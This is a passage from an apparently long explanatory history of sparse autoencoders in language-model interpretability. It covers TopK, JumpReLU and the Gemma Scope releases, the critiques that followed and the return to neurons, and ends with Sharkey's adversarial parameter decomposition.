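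Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage by holding fixed which latents were active and finding the activation strengths that gave the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the learned strengths in autoencoders trained with L1, but not in TopK autoencoders. Correcting the strengths closed only part of the gap between the two types, which agrees with the DeepMind team's finding for gating.

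Without preventive measures, up to 90% of latents died in some of OpenAI's tests. Two changes reduced this to 7% in the 16-million-latent dictionary. The team started each latent's encoder direction equal to its decoder direction, and they added a second loss that trains the most promising dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. This gives dead latents a gradient that can revive them. The result undermines Conjecture's use of dead latents as a sign that a dictionary was too large. If changing the initialisation and loss can revive most dead latents, their number reflects the training procedure as much as it reflects how many features the model has.

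The reconstructions were still far from complete. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's output, GPT-4's language-modelling loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of the pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream harms a model so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The team also acknowledged that many randomly sampled activations, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning.

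They cited the December 2022 report, Yun and colleagues, and the two papers of 2023 as work that had applied sparse autoencoders to language models. They credited Wright and Sharkey with pointing out shrinkage in these autoencoders, and thanked 19 people, including Sharkey, for discussions. But the standard autoencoder they set out to improve was Anthropic's.

### Google DeepMind and the Gemma models

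TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, however simple or complicated the text. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., July 2024) proposed an alternative activation function, JumpReLU, that lets the number vary. It leaves a latent's value unchanged if the value exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each latent learns its own threshold.

With a plain ReLU, interference often leaves a latent's value slightly above zero when its feature is absent. Lowering the encoder's offset removes these false positives, but it also lowers every genuine activation. A threshold removes the false positives without changing the activations above it.

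The team also replaced L1 with a penalty on L0, the number of active latents. Each active latent adds a fixed amount λ to the loss, whatever its strength. With λ = 1, the total loss in the worked example is 1 at x = 2 and 4 at x = 0, so the best activation is exactly 2. The L0 penalty does not shrink features that stay active, but it still removes any feature weaker than the square root of λ, because leaving it out increases the loss by less than the penalty would.

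Researchers had generally avoided this penalty because it gives no gradient, since a tiny change in a latent's threshold usually changes nothing on a given input. Across many inputs, however, raising the threshold switches the latent off on some of them. The DeepMind team estimated the average effect from inputs where the latent's value was very close to its threshold.

On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, JumpReLU gave more faithful reconstructions than gating at the same L0, and equalled or slightly beat TopK. Human raters found latents from all three methods about equally interpretable, so the new designs had improved fidelity but not interpretability.

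Google DeepMind then used JumpReLU in *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public release of more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total. They covered every layer and sublayer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models, and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. Training took over 20% of the compute used for GPT-3. The activations for a single site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model filled about 100 tebibytes, whereas Conjecture had stored 8 gigabytes per layer. The team released the weights because few researchers outside industry could afford such a collection. The paper cited Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues for the initial work on the method.

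In December 2025, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues released *Gemma Scope 2*, which extended the coverage to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. They kept JumpReLU but changed the penalty to push the number of active latents towards a chosen target. They also added a penalty that eliminated latents active on more than 10% of tokens, which the earlier JumpReLU design had produced as a side effect. The release also includes transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations.

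In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's researchers said they had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, though they hoped the release would be useful to others. Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation still presented the second version as current in August 2026.

### Which terms and practices lasted

Work on the method continues outside the large laboratories. *OrtSAE*, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference, introduced a penalty on latents that point in similar directions to stop narrow features from taking over parts of broader ones.

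Much of this work relies on open tools. SAELens is a software library for training and loading autoencoders, and the download page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* explains how to use that model with SAELens. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up what a latent responds to. Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom announced it as a platform for SAE research in March 2024, according to the references in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). In May 2026 the site added autoencoders that an outside group, Decode Research, had trained for Google's newer Gemma 4 models (Neuronpedia, 2026).

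| Term or practice | Where it came from | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The name "sparse autoencoder" | Older work, including Andrew Ng's 2011 notes | Standard |
| L1 training | Older statistics and work on word embeddings; the 2022 report and both 2023 papers used it | Gemma Scope 2 penalises the number of active latents instead |
| Oversized dictionaries | Sparse coding in the 1990s | Standard; up to about a million latents in Gemma Scope 2 |
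| Dead-latent checks | The 2022 report, as a guide to dictionary size; Anthropic then treated dead latents as a fault to repair | Researchers try to prevent dead latents; Gemma Scope 2 keeps the initialisation that OpenAI used for this |
| Comparing dictionaries | The 2022 report, to find the correct size | Now a way to study how far training runs agree; Gemma Scope 2 includes autoencoders that differ only in their random seed |
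| Automated scoring | OpenAI's 2023 work on neurons; Cunningham applied it to latents | Standard, often in simpler forms; in Gemma Scope 2, a model guesses which texts activate a latent |
| "Feature splitting" | Anthropic, 2023 | Still in use, and still an open problem |
| SAELens and Neuronpedia | Joseph Bloom, Johnny Lin and other developers | Both in use |

Researchers still count dead latents and compare dictionaries, the two practices most specific to the 2022 report, but no longer to find the correct number of features. The parts of the design that survive unchanged, such as the single hidden layer and the oversized dictionary, were also in Anthropic's 2023 paper, so a laboratory that used them could have taken them from there. The papers on gating and TopK both cite Anthropic's version as their starting point.

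### Citation and influence

Citations can leave out work that influenced a paper. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) credits only Bricken and colleagues with proposing sparse autoencoders, but it writes the encoder as c = ReLU(Mx + b), using the same letters as Conjecture's report. Anthropic's notation is different. The formula probably reached the paper through Cunningham and colleagues, who used the same notation.

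Citations don't necessarily show influence. The papers on gating, TopK and JumpReLU all cite the December 2022 report, but only as early work in the area, and none attributes a design choice to it. OpenAI's researchers thanked Sharkey, which shows that they talked to him but not what they learned.

The evidence of influence is better for Sharkey's later work. Rajamanoharan and colleagues wrote that Wright and Sharkey had "raised awareness of shrinkage", and they built gating to overcome the limits of Wright and Sharkey's fix. In their list of contributions, they also say that discussions about shrinkage with Lewis Smith, a colleague at DeepMind, inspired the design. But Wright and Sharkey may only have sped up the work on shrinkage. Statisticians had known for decades that L1 penalties shrink estimates, Anthropic was experimenting with other penalties, and Glen Taggart independently developed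 a method similar to gating at about the same time.

Gemma Scope 2 is the clearest case of adoption. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of its autoencoders with end-to-end training, a method Sharkey helped develop at Apollo Research, and cited the paper that introduced it.

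## Where sparse autoencoders fell short, and why Sharkey moved to decomposing parameters

End-to-end training addressed one of several problems with SAEs that Sharkey had listed when reviewing Conjecture's report in late 2023. SAEs find directions that are separable in the activations, but the network may not use those directions, and Sharkey thought they were probably too fine-grained. SAEs also don't show how features interact, so a list of features doesn't explain a computation. The other problems were shrinkage and that SAEs didn't work well on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Sharkey and collaborators were working on all four.

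### Features the network uses

Sharkey illustrated the first problem in *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A network's activations might differ slightly depending on how a cat is standing, and a close enough look at them will turn up a separate group for each position. But if every later step of the network treats the groups alike, the network has one variable, "cat", and the positions are only a pattern in the data.

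Ordinary SAE training doesn't distinguish the parts of an activation that affect the model's output from the parts that don't, because it only measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activation. For example, an activation might have two perpendicular parts, one of length 10 that later layers ignore and one of length 1 that determines the next word. If the SAE can use only one latent, keeping the long part gives a squared error of 1 and keeping the short part gives 100, so training keeps the long part even though later layers ignore it.

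Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), including Sharkey, changed the SAE's training objective in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They put the SAE's reconstruction back into the language model, ran the remaining layers, and penalised the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the originals. In the example above, this favours the short part. On GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, ordinary SAEs needed more than twice as many active latents per token as these SAEs to preserve as much of the model's performance.

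A reconstruction trained only to match the output might reach the right prediction through different computations in the later layers. The team therefore tried a second version that also penalised errors in those layers' activations. It did about as well and stayed closer to the original computation. This was progress on the first problem, but the method still produced a list of directions at one point in the network. To study how features interact, researchers had to insert SAEs at several layers, and their errors add up. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq, a colleague of Sharkey's at Apollo, estimated that inserting even one SAE typically reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

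### Are latents basic units?

Many researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find a complete list of indivisible features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), again including Sharkey, tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some were near-copies of latents the smaller SAE already had. Others improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. To test indivisibility, they trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first, treating each latent's direction as a data point. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active at a time, and explained roughly 55% of the variance in 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 SAE. The pieces often made sense. For example, a latent for Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people.

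Choosing a dictionary size also means choosing how finely to divide concepts, and nothing in the SAE's training shows which division the network uses. This problem remains even if one objects that a concept can have parts and still be real, and that 55% leaves a lot unexplained. By then, researchers outside Sharkey's own laboratory shared his criticisms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which reviewed the limits of the method, had co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

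### The comparison with linear probes

An SAE might be useful even if its latents are not basic units. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a practical test of SAEs in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike the training data, such as attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

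A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations with labelled examples, was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents could, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also generalised worse than the one trained on the originals. The SAE had evidently lost information that the task needed, so picking better latents would not have fully solved the problem.

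The team deprioritised basic research on SAEs. They suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they did not think SAEs were useless. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, described a broader change of strategy, from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to directly solving problems that matter for AI safety.

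Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied to results like these in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Training a probe requires knowing what to look for and labeling examples of it, whereas an SAE needs no labels and so can find concepts that nobody thought to test for. This seems right, but it considerably narrows the claim made for SAEs. On this view, they generate hypotheses that people then have to check by other means.

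Researchers had a similar argument about steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and that SAEs were not competitive. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) attributed part of the failure to the choice of latents, because a latent that responds to a concept in the input often has little effect on the output. Discarding latents with weak effects on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made it competitive with supervised methods. This result answers the comparison with other trained methods better than it answers the comparison with prompting.

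### Partly random autoencoders

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested again how well SAEs recover features from artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, scoring recovery as the 2022 report had. Their data had 32 times as many features as dimensions (3,200 features in 100 dimensions), compared with only twice as many in the 2022 data, and about 20 features were active at once. They gave four modern SAE designs the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active latents.

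When all the features were equally common, TopK, the design OpenAI had used, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the rest 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common features. All four still explained about 71% of the variance. So an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well even when most of its directions are wrong, as Sharkey's team had feared before their first experiment.

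Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, two open language models, alongside versions in which they had restricted the learning. One version had random dictionary directions that never changed. Another had directions that could move, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. The third had a fixed random encoder, so that chance largely decided which inputs activated each latent. The restricted versions came close to the fully trained ones on four standard measures:

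| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. This weakens much of the evidence in favour of newer designs. The trained SAEs may still have learned something, because the restricted versions themselves learned a good deal. Even with a fixed dictionary, training can adjust when each latent is active. A direction held to a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can also have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. That is large in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions usually have a similarity of around 0.02.

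### Were neurons good enough?

The case for SAEs had rested on the claim that ordinary neurons were too tangled to study. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged that claim in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for circuits, small sets of units that together produce a behaviour. Their main test was subject–verb agreement. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has".

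They ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated influence on this preference, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence types. They kept the top-ranked units, the circuit, set all the others to their average activations, and checked on new sentences whether the preference survived. They also tested whether removing only the circuit destroyed the preference.

Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after the network has mixed the neurons together. Arora's team instead used the neurons' own activations, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced the usual method of estimating influence with one that is more accurate and needs less computation. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results, and circuits of neurons were as small as circuits of SAE latents. Using neurons also requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction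 error.

The test covered only four types of simple sentence, and a small circuit isn't necessarily understandable. But Arora and colleagues also found interpretable groups of neurons in a harder task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city. Some neurons handled the step from city to state, and changing them altered the model's answer.

By late 2026 this view had spread, including to Goodfire, the interpretability company Sharkey had joined in 2025. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition and could study networks directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that keeping only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the tested parts of one model raised its loss by just 2.9%.

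*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, suggests why neurons had looked worse than they were. Researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire, whereas Shone and Dunlap asked what it adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron looked polysemantic because it fired on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of a Gospel, but it was adding the name "John" in both cases. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So neurons, like SAE latents, tend to do worse than probes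 when labels are already available.

The argument continues in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, which leaves far more for a person to interpret.

Anthropic continued to use SAEs in 2026. *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) called them "a valuable tool" for characterising behaviours that matter for safety. Anthropic's researchers look for latents that are active in worrying transcripts, then use those latents to monitor other transcripts. They complained that even a short transcript produces thousands of latent activations, and that many of these concern syntax or particular words.

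As a remedy, they averaged the activations over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages. In one test, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary SAE's most active latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the new one's included latents for incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the new SAE's description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten from a description, it succeeded 74% of the time with the new SAE's descriptions and 95% with the ordinary SAE's.

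In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team would focus on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full explanation, the ambition that first made SAEs attractive, was thus no longer the main goal at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, though neither had abandoned SAEs as a tool.

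### Why Sharkey turned to parameters

Sharkey kept the same goal but turned to studying a network's parameters, or weights, which are the fixed numbers it learns in training. He thinks the weights carry out the network's algorithm, so researchers should look for its parts there. This would also settle the question about the cats, because the network's real variables would be the ones its computations act on.

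Sharkey also gives the example of the days of the week, which some networks arrange in a circle so that the same rotation turns each day into the next. An SAE might learn separate latents for "the day after Tuesday" and "the day after Wednesday" but miss the rotation they share. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output, have the same weakness. A transcoder would need a million latents to describe a layer that merely passed on a million features unchanged.

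Attention layers gave Sharkey a more practical motive. Sharkey had worked with several students on decomposing them and told Daniel Filan in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that one could make some progress by adding "an SAE here or transcoder there". But Sharkey never found this conceptually satisfying and wanted a method that would work on any architecture without modification. Bushnaq had been thinking about how to decompose networks from a different starting point, and their first method, published in 2025, combined the two lines of thought. It needed a lot of memory, since every component took up as much as the whole network.

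### How parameter decomposition works

The latest version is in Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, plus a small remainder:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how much of the direction v_c is in the input and adds that amount of u_c to the output. For instance, the matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and triples the second is the sum of a piece that doubles the first and a piece that triples the second. On the input (1, 0), the second piece outputs zero, so deleting it would not change the result.

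The aim is to split the language model's parameters into pieces, only a few of which are needed on any input. A second network learns to estimate how necessary each piece is, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. To check the estimates, training multiplies each piece by some number between g_c and 1 and requires the language model's predictions to stay nearly the same. A piece is therefore left intact when g_c = 1, and can be scaled down by any amount or removed entirely when g_c = 0.

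The predictions must hold under every combination of deletions because the effects of two pieces can cancel. Suppose one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both changes nothing, so both would count as unnecessary under a laxer test, but deleting either one alone shifts the output by 5. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the method tries some at random and also searches for the ones that change the predictions most. This search is why the method is called adversarial parameter decomposition.

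The same rule discourages feature splitting, and SAEs have no such rule. If the method replaced one general piece with a hundred narrow ones, each marked as necessary on only a few inputs, the test would sometimes switch on the other ninety-nine as well and ruin the output.

### Results on a small language model

Braun and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and each token needed 205 on average. Weighting each piece by its estimated necessity raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.99, a level the original had reached after about 9% of its training. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 had done about as well on this measure while replacing only one layer, but the models are too different for the comparison to mean much.

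The team also compared parameter decomposition with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For the same number of active parts, parameter decomposition harmed the model's predictions less. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the transcoders were trained to copy each layer's activations, while parameter decomposition was trained to preserve the final output. When the team trained and tested both methods on a range of matching objectives, parameter decomposition no longer had a clear lead, although it did better than transcoders on objectives it had not been trained on. Its components were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents, once the team excluded components with very low estimated necessity.

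Most pieces of the attention layer that the team studied spanned several heads, and many had recognisable functions. One pair jointly linked a verb such as "is" or "seems" to an earlier "it".

With this method, the team also found that a circuit can reproduce a model's prediction without explaining it. For the sentence "The princess lost her crown", six pieces were enough to make the model predict "her" with a probability of 0.90, higher than the full model's 0.59. But when an adversary restored the most harmful combination of the supposedly irrelevant pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that held up much better had 150 pieces, and the team did not try to explain all of it. Braun and colleagues believe that many published circuits have the same flaw as the six-piece one.

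Their own decomposition is not very robust either. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25, at which point the predictions had nothing to do with the original ones. They don't know how much robustness to demand, since a strong enough adversary can also break decompositions that seem correct. To test editing, they changed one piece by hand to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects.

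The largest limit of parameter decomposition is scale, since nobody has yet shown that it works on a model people would use. A model with 67 million parameters is about the size of the Pythia model that Cunningham's group studied with SAEs in 2023, and by the following year researchers had applied SAEs to GPT-4.

### What it inherits from sparse autoencoders

Filan suggested to Sharkey that parameter decomposition was almost a sparse autoencoder for the network itself. Sharkey agreed that there were many parallels but didn't want to overstate them. Both methods are meant to give a short description of a network, using a few items at a time from a list that can be longer than the number of dimensions. With both, researchers trade accuracy against sparsity and provide more items than they expect to need, because some will go unused. Braun and Sharkey also started developing both methods on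 toy models whose correct answers they knew.

Parameter decomposition may revive the idea of counting a network's features, which the Conjecture team had hoped to do with dead latents in December 2022. When Braun and colleagues increased the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number, the number in use stayed roughly constant, whereas larger transcoders kept splitting their features. This could mean that the network has about that many parts. But such counts can depend on the training procedure, as they did with dead latents, and the evidence so far comes from toy models and two small language models.
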